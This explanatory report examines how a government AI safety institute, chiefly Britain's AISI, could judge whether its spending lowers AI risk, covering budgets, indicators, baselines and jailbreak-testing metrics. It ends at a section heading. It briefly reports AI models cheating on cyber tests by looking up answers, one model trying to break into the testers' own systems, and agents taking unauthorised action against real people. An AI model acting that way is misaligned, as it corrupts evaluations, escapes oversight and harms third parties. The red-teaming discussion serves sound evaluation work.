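# How a government AI safety institute can tell whether its spending works

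## What a safety institute buys, and what evaluating it means

A national AI safety institute is a government body that studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and reports on their dangers to ministers and often to the companies that build them. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, France, India, Singapore and Australia have since set up similar bodies. Their work has no sales figures or waiting lists to judge it by, so governments need another way to tell whether the public money spent on it achieves anything.

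The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the most material for answering that question. It is probably the best funded of these bodies, it has an in-house team that studies its results, and its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has commissioned an outside evaluation.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later told the New York Times that they had said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them (May 2026 report, carried by The Indian Express). Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders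 at Bletchley Park.

It was then called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, announced the present name on 14 February 2025 and explained it ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. A study that marked AISI down for neglecting bias would therefore be judging its spending against a task that ministers have told it to leave to others.

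AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to change a model or hold one back. Its researchers also do not learn how the leading models were trained. *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, said that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In May 2026 it still had no regulatory power, so it has to rely on persuasion.

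### What the money pays for

The spending falls into four kinds: testing models, in-house research, grants to outside researchers, and advice to governments.

Testing is the best known of an institute's activities. Ilott and Leung describe three methods. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, experts probe the model by hand for dangerous knowledge or ways around its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop misuse. In human uplift studies, ordinary users attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much the help improved their chances of success. AISI tested 16 models in its first year. It does not certify any of them as safe, and it keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material.

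The in-house research aims partly to improve those tests and partly to develop remedies. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and the use of AI to manipulate people. When it was published, the cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests, and the autonomous systems team had written 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which other governments and some leading developers now use.

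Grants pay for work that the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not do itself. The Systemic Safety Grants had £8.5m earmarked, with a first phase of £4m for about 20 projects, or about £200,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The UK government added a £5m Challenge Fund in March 2025. AISI puts its total grant funding at more than £15m. The Alignment Project, a larger fund that AISI runs with partners, had reached £27m by February 2026.

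Advice is the hardest of the four to put a cost on. AISI briefs British and allied governments, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and has provided the secretariat for the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser when the New York Times wrote about the institute in May 2026.

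The budget tables give AISI a single line, so they don't show how much goes to each kind of spending. Pay cannot account for most of the budget. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees and gave £145,000 as the top salary below the senior leaders. If all 100 earned that much, the bill before pensions and employer's taxes would be £14.5m, less than a quarter of a year's budget. Computing, contractors and grants presumably take much of the rest. An evaluator would first want the actual split, because testing and grants produce different things on different timescales.

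### Reconciling the budget figures

People cite five funding figures for AISI, which look inconsistent mainly because they cover different years. The oldest is the initial £100m the government announced for the taskforce in April 2023, before the institute existed.

The best guide to later years is a table in *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025), published in October 2025. AISI has £66m for the financial year 2025/26, then £60m for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Those four years add up to the £240m that the government had announced at the Spending Review in June 2025, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as a single sum. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two figures. In September 2026, for example, Mint set "the £240 million it got" in 2025 beside an annual budget of about £66m, as if the £240m were a lump sum on top of the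 yearly budget.

The October 2025 plan was to cut the budget by 9% in cash terms and then hold it flat, so inflation would reduce its real value. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations". It also warned that all the figures in the table are a guide and may differ from what it finally spends, because it can move money between years and programmes.

The New York Times gave the £360m figure in May 2026 as the government money behind AISI, but without a breakdown, and the official figures do not add up to it. The taskforce's £100m and the £240m make £340m, and adding the £66m for 2025/26 makes £406m. The £360m could be a total for 2023 to 2030 if the institute had spent about £54m before April 2025, but that is a guess. The figure is therefore too uncertain to use when dividing AISI's results by its cost.

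On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120m for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the money a few days later. The £120m and the earlier £240m add up to £360m, but this matches the newspaper's total only by coincidence, because the newspaper printed its figure five months before the announcement. HM Treasury stated no period for the new money, although the same announcement spread another body's £23m "over the next three years". If AISI's £120m also covers three years, from April 2027, its annual budget rises from £60m to £100m. A longer period would make the rise smaller.

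The American counterpart is far smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also used to be called an AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55m for NIST's work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Members of Congress give the same two sums in an April 2026 letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI also received $10m in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

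AISI's £60m is about $80m at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, or eight times CAISI's funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at "almost six", which is too low on the official numbers. Eight may be a ceiling, though, because AISI's budget covers research and grants as well as testing, and some of the other $45m at NIST may pay for comparable research.

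CAISI's next budget was still undecided in the autumn of 2026. A bill before the House would give it $20m a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100m. But when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, Congress had passed none of that year's regular spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

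AI researchers and civil servants use the word "evaluation" for different things. A researcher at AISI means a test of a model, such as whether it can plan a cyber-attack or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. An analyst in a government department means a study of whether public spending worked. Calling the first "model testing" and the second "programme evaluation", or "evaluation" for short, makes them easier to keep apart.

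Technically excellent testing can still be a poor use of public money. The developer may already know what a test will show, so the result may change nothing. A crude test may be worth paying for if it leads a developer to fix a problem it had missed.

The Treasury's Magenta Book is the UK government's standard guidance on evaluating programmes, and its companion, the Green Book, covers weighing costs and benefits. *DSIT evaluation strategy* (DSIT, 2025) commits the department to following both.

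Monitoring is the routine counting of what a programme does, such as the 16 models tested in the first year. That count shows that the institute was active, but not whether anyone was safer.

A process evaluation assesses how well people carried out the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. A process evaluation would examine when the testers got access, what delayed them, and whether six days was soon enough for the people who needed the findings.

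In an impact evaluation, the evaluator asks what changed because of the spending. AISI's red team broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back. An evaluator would check whether OpenAI fixed the problem and whether the fix kept working, then ask whether OpenAI would have made the fix without AISI.

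Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AISI, so evaluators have to estimate it. In this case, some fixes might have been made anyway, because OpenAI has its own safety staff and outsiders also find weaknesses. For example, academics in Italy recently used poetry to get bomb-making instructions out of a model.

Additionality is the share of an observed result that would not have occurred without the spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI reports 10 weaknesses in a model and the developer fixes all 10 before release. If the developer's own testers would have caught 6 of them in time, the counterfactual is 6 fixes, and additionality is (10 − 6) / 10, or 40%. Additionality also depends on the date at which it is measured. If the developer would have found the other 4 a month after release, AISI contributed a month of protection against those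 4, and by the end of that month the additionality of the fixes is zero.

An economic evaluation compares results with cost. In the invented example, if the testing cost £2m and produced 4 additional fixes, each cost £500,000. Dividing by all 10 fixes would give £200,000 each and make the programme look more cost-effective than it was, so the analyst has to estimate how many fixes would have happened without the testing before calculating the cost per fix. The analyst then has to ask what harm a fix prevents, and whether £2m in grants would have prevented more.

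DSIT expects to spend roughly 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it, depending on the programme's size and how much is already known. On a budget of £60m a year, that would be £0.6m to £6m.

### Why the effect is hard to see

In the same strategy, DSIT named three difficulties that it faces across its science and technology spending. All three apply to AISI, in some respects more severely than to an ordinary research programme.

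One difficulty is establishing a counterfactual. Science funders choose the proposals most likely to succeed, and there are usually few of them, so it is hard to run an experiment or find a fair comparison group. The first round of Systemic Safety Grants had about 20 projects, and the winners would probably have outdone the rejected applicants even if nobody had been funded.

AISI's researchers can measure an AI model's effect in an uplift study by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. No one can measure the institute's own effect this way, because there is only one institute and only a handful of frontier developers for it to influence. A country without an institute can't serve as the control either. Developers release much the same models around the world, so if AISI prompts a fix, users in countries that paid nothing for it also benefit.

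CAISI, a similar body with an eighth of the money, looks like the natural comparison for AISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Transformer also reports that the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Comparing only two institutes can't statistically separate the effect of money from the effects of these other differences. A count of credits also leaves out anything CAISI told developers in private.

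Long delays are the next difficulty on DSIT's list. Research programmes run for years, and their benefits may take decades. AISI's delays depend on the kind of spending. A developer can act on a test result within days, but a grant for basic research may produce nothing usable before the current budget ends in 2030. For some diplomatic work, the benefits have no fixed date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable protections, and AISI later helped work out specific thresholds. Most of a threshold's value comes when a model crosses it and governments respond, but the Treasury will have to decide on AISI's funding before it knows whether they do.

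DSIT also pointed to indirect links between programmes and outcomes. Benefits from research spread widely, and discoveries build on one another, so it is hard to credit any of them to a single source of funds. AISI lowers most risks only when others act on its work, such as when a developer changes a model, a minister makes a rule or a standards body adopts a method. Secrecy makes these effects harder to trace, because some of the institute's most important findings go only to particular companies and security agencies, and an outside evaluator may be unable to find out how they were used.

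Two further difficulties come from the subject itself. The first is that AISI's greatest success might be a disaster that never happens, such as a biological attack that someone gave up on because a chatbot refused to help. The second is that AISI is not the only safeguard. According to a Westminster Brief transcript, when an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure responsible AI, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named regulation at the point of use, AISI, and a growing private industry in AI assurance. A year without a disaster would be consistent with any of these working, or with none of them working and the country having been lucky.

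Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a safety institute works, even if it greatly reduces the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an effective institute would cut the chance of a major AI-enabled disaster from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would then be about 82% (0.98¹⁰) without the institute and 90% (0.99¹⁰) with it. After ten such years, an observer who had given the institute a 50% chance of working would raise that only to about 53%. A disaster would be stronger evidence against the institute, but not conclusive. The chance of at least one in the decade would be about 18% without the institute and 10% with it, so the same observer would drop from 50% to about 34%.

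Incidents do not settle political arguments either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told a House hearing that the attack underlined the urgency of CAISI's mission, FedScoop reported. He may well be right, but if people take a quiet year as proof that an institute works and a bad year as proof that it needs more money, the record of incidents cannot be evidence for or against the institute. Evaluators need evidence from earlier in the chain, about what developers and officials did with the findings.

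The other difficulty is how quickly models change. In a House of Lords debate on the 2026 reorganisation of AISI's parent department, reported by Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko said that 12 months is "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". At that rate, a two-year evaluation describes the testing of models six generations old, and AISI's four-year budget spans twelve generations. By the time the evaluator reports, the developers may have replaced the safeguards in question and the institute may have dropped the tests. The institute's remit can also change, as it did in February 2025.

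DSIT generally deals with delay by using process evaluations and early impact findings to correct programmes while they are still running. This should suit AISI, because facts about how it works, such as how early its testers get access and how fast a report reaches the right engineer, stay useful from one model to the next. But these quick findings are mostly about process, and an institute could get early access and deliver every report on time while developers fixed only what they would have fixed anyway.

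## How spending is meant to lower risk, and what to measure along the way

Money spent on testing AI models lowers risk only if testers, engineers and officials each act in turn and would-be attackers then give up. A theory of change is a written list of the steps by which spending should lead to a result, with the assumption behind each step. In a review for DSIT, *What methods work for evaluating the impact of public investments in RD&I*, Rosemberg, Obando and El-Rayyes (2024) looked at 107 evaluations of research and innovation programmes and concluded that a robust evaluation needs a theory of change at its core.

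The government has published something close to one for AISI. According to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, which strengthens safeguards and helps companies weigh the risks when they release a model. The government presents these steps as facts, but an evaluator has to treat them as claims that might be false and decide in advance what evidence would disprove them.

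### From a budget to a lower risk

The table does this for model testing. The indicators are suggestions, and several depend on records that only the developers hold.

| Step | Assumption | What would show that it failed | Indicator and data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | The budget attracts people who can test the newest models | Testers leave for the developers faster than AISI can replace them | Share of technical staff who stay for two years (staff records) |
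| Access | Developers open their models early enough, and fully enough, for a proper test | A major model goes on sale untested, or testers see only the public version | Days of access before release, for every frontier model, with zero for those AISI never saw (access log, public release dates) |
| Test | The test draws out what a determined attacker could get from the model | Someone else soon gets far more out of the same model | Gap between AISI's score and the best score anyone reaches in the next six months (repeat tests) |
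| Finding | The result is news to the people who receive it | The developer already had the weakness on its list | Share of findings absent from a list the developer files before the test (the filed lists) |
| Report | The finding reaches someone who can act while there is still time | The report arrives after release, or never gets past a liaison office | Days from finding to receipt by the responsible engineer or official (AISI's disclosure log) |
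| Changed decision | The recipient has the means and a reason to act | The company or the minister carries on as planned | Share of serious findings after which the recipient documents a change within 90 days (developers' change records, ministerial papers) |
| Lower risk | Attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere | Another model gives the same help for little money | Lowest cost of getting dangerous help from any widely available model (regular tests of all leading models) |

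The whole chain is much less likely to hold than any one step. As an illustration, if each of the seven assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 21% (0.8⁷). Extra effort can do more at a weak step than at a strong one. Raising a step from 40% to 80% would double the chance that the whole chain holds, while raising one from 80% to 90% would increase it by an eighth.

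AISI has done well at hiring, by its own count. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that DSIT had one AI researcher in June 2023. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and in October 2026 it put its technical staff at over 100. But headcount can grow while the best testers leave for the companies whose models they tested, so retention is the better indicator.

Access is more fragile, because developers give it voluntarily and can withdraw it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs much more access than an ordinary user gets. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch. The questioner wanted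 the institute to have the power to delay a launch. Two early tests of important models are a good sign for this step, but they don't show how many other important models AISI saw late or never, so the indicator has to include models that score zero.

Even with full access, a test can mislead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in AISI's cyber tests, for instance by searching online for the answers. A model that looks up the answer may get a score that overstates its ability. How often AISI's findings are right is a large question in itself, but a wrong finding can affect the later steps in the theory of change as easily as a right one.

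AISI's findings are meant to help governments understand the risks and developers fix them. An engineer can often act on a report within days, but a minister who learns that a model is dangerous may be able to do little except call the company, since AISI cannot block a release. The responses of developers and governments therefore need separate figures. In a combined figure, a high rate of fixes by developers could hide inaction by ministers, or the reverse.

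The last step is probably the weakest. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a whole range of requests it should refuse. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. If AISI helped OpenAI double the cost of jailbreaking its model, an attacker willing to use any of the four would still need only about $58.

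Anyone can download and run open-weight models and easily remove their safeguards, which limits how long any fix can last. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best of these models trail closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. So even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may keep a given cyber ability from attackers for only about half a year. That delay can still be worth paying for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes it as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare before the ability becomes widely available. The "lower risk" at the end of the chain is therefore often a delay, which an evaluator should record in months.

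### Shorter chains for the other spending

Research, grants and advice reach the same end by different routes.

| Spending | Chain | Assumption most likely to fail | Indicator and data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research | Staff time → a method or tool → other testers or developers adopt it → better tests or safeguards → lower risk | Users gain something they could not easily have built | Number of outside bodies that used the tool in a test they acted on (user survey, published test reports) |
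| Grants | Award → project → usable result → a developer or standards body takes it up → safer models | Somebody is able and willing to use the result | Share of projects with a documented user within three years (follow-up of every grant holder) |
| Advice | Evidence → briefing → an official sees the risk differently → a different decision → a better-prepared country | The briefing arrives before the decision | Share of briefings that come before a named decision and appear in its papers (departmental records) |

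Grants take the longest to show results. AISI's Challenge Fund is meant to close research gaps that stand in the way of safe and secure AI (Contracts Finder, 2025). AISI announced the first 60 projects under the Alignment Project only in February 2026. A three-year follow-up of those projects would report in 2029, near the end of the current budget, so for most of that time the only measure will be whether researchers are on schedule.

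One of AISI's own descriptions of its mission suggests a way to measure advice, which looks like the vaguest of the three. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a research contract notice on Find Tender, describes the mission as minimising the surprise to the country, and to humanity, from unexpected advances in AI. Surprise can be measured if officials write down, before and after a briefing, how likely they think it is that some model will complete a particular kind of cyber-attack within a year. Suppose an official says 10% before and 60% after, and the event then happens. The squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for the first forecast and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for the second. If the average error over many forecasts fell after briefings, that would show that the briefings left officials better informed. It would not show that officials acted on what they learned,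 so the forecasts belong in the middle of the chain from spending to lower risk.

### Why the record of harm cannot be the main indicator

For the disasters AISI most wants to prevent, there is almost no harm to count, so an evaluator cannot replace these indicators with a count of harm, even though taxpayers care about harm.

In the invented example used earlier, the yearly chance of disaster is 1% if AISI works and 2% if it achieves nothing. Over three years, about as long as AISI has existed, the chance of no disaster is 0.99³, or 97.0%, if it works and 0.98³, or 94.1%, if it does not.

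The ratio of the two, 0.970 / 0.941, is 1.03. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. A ratio of 1 favours neither. With a ratio of 1.03, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that AISI works should raise that to 50.8%.

Waiting longer adds evidence very slowly. Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by about 1.01, so it would take 108 years to reach a ratio of 3, which is still modest evidence, and 295 years to reach 20. The yearly risk from AI models is also unlikely to stay at 1% for even a decade, because their abilities are growing quickly. AISI's testers estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber task a model can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

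More common harms produce larger counts. AISI's remit includes fraud and AI-generated child abuse images, and police forces record thousands of such crimes. But the totals also depend on many things besides AISI's work, above all how capable and widespread the models are. If AI-enabled fraud grew by 30% in a year when it would have grown by 40% without AISI, then AISI succeeded even though fraud rose sharply. Crime counts are useful for deciding where AISI should work, but they are a poor measure of its success because they mostly reflect the progress of the technology.

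### Near misses and intermediate outcomes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation and nuclear safety rely on near misses because they are much more common than disasters and so can provide much more evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that near misses would happen 20 times a year without an effective institute and 10 times with one. If they occur independently of each other, a year with exactly 10 is about 21 times as likely with an effective institute as without one. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to provide equally strong evidence.

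Testing dangerous models creates some danger of its own, which the simple chain from budget to lower risk leaves out. In one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber tests in 2026, a model faced a task that the testers had set up wrongly and that had no solution. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, and the attempt might have worked if those systems had been less secure. AISI later disclosed a worse case in one of its posts, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. An evaluator should count such dangers against any reduction in risk that the spending achieves.

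A serious weakness of near misses as an indicator is that people have to notice and report them. Suppose the true number falls from 20 a year to 10, while better monitoring raises the share people notice from 30% to 60%. The recorded number is then 6 in both years, and the institute appears to have achieved nothing. If the institute also doubles its testing, it will probably provoke more incidents, so the count needs to be a rate, such as incidents per thousand test runs. The near misses people notice may also have little to do with the disasters they fear. A hundred escapes from test systems are some evidence about the risk from autonomous AI agents, but almost none about the risk from biological weapons.

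Britain also appears to lack a system for collecting incident reports. In March 2026 an MP or peer asked the government how AISI receives systematic information about incidents with autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that close collaboration with developers enables information-sharing, but named no reporting scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies that report voluntarily may report less after an embarrassing year, and the drop in reported incidents would look like progress.

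The other substitute is an intermediate outcome, something that a developer, official or researcher did differently, well before any effect on harm. For example, a developer blocks a method of attack or delays a launch by two weeks. Such events happen many times a year, they have dates, and an evaluator can interview the people responsible. Showing that AISI's findings led to them takes separate evidence. Intermediate outcomes also leave untested the last and shakiest assumption in the chain, that the change reduces harm. A fix to one model counts even if attackers quickly move to another, and a change in a minister's decision counts even if the new decision is worse.

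On balance, an institute should judge its spending mainly by intermediate outcomes and use near misses as a check. Intermediate outcomes are the latest stage in the chain from spending to lower risk at which there are enough cases to count and people to ask about them.

### What AISI publishes about itself

An output is what the institute produces, and an outcome is what others do differently as a result. AISI's public accounts of its work mostly describe outputs.

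In the May 2024 progress report, the institute's chair listed its researchers, a planned office in San Francisco, new partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes, and three "products": a set of model tests, the Inspect testing software and an international review of the science. AISI had bought, signed, made or helped to make all of these. Listing them was reasonable for a body less than a year old, since outputs have to come before any effect on risk.

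*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), lists ten achievements. Most are again outputs: more than 30 models tested since the institute opened, up from 16 a year earlier, new statistical methods, a paper in *Science* on AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and crisis exercises across government. AISI's clearer strategy and stronger leadership are inputs, as is the money in its grant programmes. The thousands of proposals those programmes attracted are a response by others, but they mainly show that researchers want funding.

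Two of the ten clearly include an outcome. Beaumont wrote that AISI helped developers to fix vulnerabilities, and that governments, companies and academics around the world use its testing tools. The partnerships are harder to place. Google DeepMind agreed to share more data with AISI than it had before, but the agreement matters because it gives AISI access, so it belongs near the start of the chain.

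Nearly all the numbers in Beaumont's list count outputs. He did not say how many fixes there were, how many organisations use the tools, or how many decisions changed after an exercise. AISI may well have these figures. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025. An evaluator with access to those channels could learn far more than the public can, and should start by asking for the three missing counts.

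The publication of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was an output, but most of the figures in it measure AI models rather than AISI's performance. By 2025 models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The best score on a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two years. An evaluator can use these results to see how quickly the problem is growing, but the increases don't mean that AISI failed.

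### An improving trend with no name on it

One trend in the same report does look like evidence of success. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes and could use a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method of attack. The attacks worked about equally well, 98% of the time on the earlier model and 89% on the later one.

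Ministers readily linked this to the AI Security Institute (AISI). In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, Narayan is quoted describing the report as a sign of how seriously the country takes responsible AI development, including working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide release. AISI was more careful, attributing the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort and money that developers put into them, and citing a training method at OpenAI and a monitoring system at Anthropic.

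The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours doesn't by itself show how much AISI contributed, because the chart doesn't show how long the later model would have held out without the institute. If it would have held out for six hours, AISI added about one hour, and if it would have held out for only one hour, AISI added about six. The published chart would be the same in both cases.

Looking at where safeguards improved most doesn't help much either. On a single model, AISI's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind. Biology is a priority for AISI, but developers have also concentrated their own defences there. Comparisons across companies are just as ambiguous. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI deep access, and their two models were the only ones FAR.AI could not break. AISI's testing may have made them stronger, or companies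 that take safeguards seriously may also be the ones that invite testers in. Google DeepMind also has a research partnership with AISI, and its parent company's model was broken for $278, but that partnership is largely about other questions.

Two models are also very little evidence of a trend. AISI picked them from more than 30 it had tested, and warned that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

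### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

An indicator that is useful for learning can become misleading once budgets or careers depend on it, because people start to improve the number instead of what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. At a safety institute, it could happen with vulnerability counts.

Beaumont reported two such counts for 2025. Work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A red-teaming exercise on AI agents with Gray Swan, a security company, found 62,000. If the Treasury judged AISI by the total, it would reward the institute for finding trivial vulnerabilities, since those are the easiest to find. AISI would then do best to drop the slow work with the two developers and run more mass competitions, even though a single universal jailbreak for biological misuse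 may matter more than thousands of small lapses by an AI shopping assistant.

The total also depends on how hard people look and on what they count as one vulnerability. FAR.AI's automated random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. Its experts then found another 385 by combining attacks by hand, which raised the count sevenfold even though Grok had not become any weaker. Some of the 448 jailbreaks probably exploit the same flaw, so one repair might stop many of them.

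Other indicators in the chain can also be gamed. A target for the number of models tested would favour small variants of models that AISI already knows. A target for the share of findings fixed would encourage testers to report easy problems and leave out awkward ones. A target for fewer near misses would reward people for not reporting them. The time needed to break safeguards can be gamed too, because a tester who works slowly makes the safeguards look stronger.

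Several precautions reduce the damage. Testers can group vulnerabilities by their underlying cause and grade each for severity on a scale that AISI fixed before the test. They can also use definitions that are hard to stretch, such as FAR.AI's rule that an attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Pairing indicators also helps, so that a high fix rate counts as good only if the average severity of reported findings has not dropped. An outsider can check a random sample of the grades. The simplest precaution is to keep the figures away from decisions about pay and budgets, although a department that spends £60m a year on an institute will find that hard to promise.

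### Baselines

A baseline is a measurement of how things stood before the work began. Without one, an evaluator has nothing to compare later figures with, and some baselines cannot be recovered afterwards.

The nearest thing AISI has to a public baseline dates from April 2024, when it tested several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. By then the institute was five months old and had already tested at least one model before its release. Researchers could partly measure how well earlier safeguards worked by attacking open-weight models from 2023 now, but they can't test closed models that developers have withdrawn.

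People's intentions are even harder to reconstruct. Once an engineer has fixed a problem, he may believe he would have found it anyway, or may politely give the testers all the credit. AISI should therefore ask a developer which weaknesses it knows about, and which it plans to fix before launch, before handing over its results. The developer could lodge the list with a third party if it did not want AISI to see it. This would take perhaps a day of somebody's time per test. Similarly, before a briefing, officials could record what they intend to decide, and grant applicants could be asked what they will do if they get no money.

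One measurement before the spending starts is rarely enough, because safeguards may already have been improving. Two or three would show the existing trend, and the evaluator could then check whether safeguards improved faster after the spending began.

Rosemberg and colleagues found that most impact evaluations take place just after a programme ends, and that phased evaluations, which make it easier to set proper baselines, are less common. DSIT chose a phased approach for AISI. It hired the research company Ipsos to design the evaluation first and carry it out afterwards, according to BidStats' *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study*. Designing the evaluation first gives Ipsos a chance to set baselines for new tests and grants, but not for the period before AISI existed.

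Rosemberg and colleagues also recommended giving every company and researcher a unique identifier so that evaluators can link one set of records to another. AISI could likewise number its findings and ask developers to use those numbers in their own repair records. Otherwise, evaluators will have to work out years later whether the "prompt issue" in one file is the "universal jailbreak" in another.

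### Keeping an indicator comparable

Even a good baseline loses its value if the measurement changes. AISI's red team broke a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours in 2026, according to the New York Times. The year before, it took seven hours. The difference is little evidence that safeguards weakened, because the 2026 testers sought hacking tips and the earlier ones sought help with biology, which developers guard against more heavily.

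The hours experts need to jailbreak a model depend on their methods as well as on the model's safeguards, and AISI is paid to improve those methods. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If its experts now use that technique, they may need fewer hours to break a model even though its safeguards are stronger than last year's.

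Tests of what models can do have the same problem. A model usually works through a scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and plan its steps. When AISI improved one model's scaffold without changing the model, the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget the old one needed. In a 2026 post, AISI reported that raising the computing limit changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how quickly the frontier appears to advance.

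The standard remedy is to run each new test on at least one old model too. Suppose last year's model scored 40% on the old test and this year's scores 50% on a harder new one. The improvement seems to be 10 points. If last year's model scores only 25% on the new test, the improvement on the same test is 25 points, so the first comparison understated it by 15 points. This works only while the old model is available, so AISI would need developers to keep some retired models accessible to its testers.

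Safeguards are probably best tested in two ways side by side. In one test, testers use the same set of attacks, with the same time and computing budget, on every model every year. FAR.AI's comparison of four models roughly did this, using 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed by experts on each. The results are comparable, but developers learn to block a fixed set of attacks, and scores can then rise while a new attack still gets through. In the other test, experts use whatever methods they like, which shows the present danger more accurately but is a poor measure of the trend. If the fixed attacks fail more often each year while the experts still get past the safeguards within an hour, developers have learned to block little beyond the known attacks.

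## Whether the institute's findings were right

Comparable figures can still be wrong. A safety institute mainly produces knowledge, so an evaluator can check the accuracy of its findings years before anyone can say whether they lowered any risk. Another team can repeat a test. Researchers can run a trial with people to see whether a model with high test scores helps them. Analysts can compare a finding with what happened later and, if the institute gave probabilities, score them as forecasts. A finding could pass all of these checks and still change nothing, because nobody has to act on it.

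### Repeating a test

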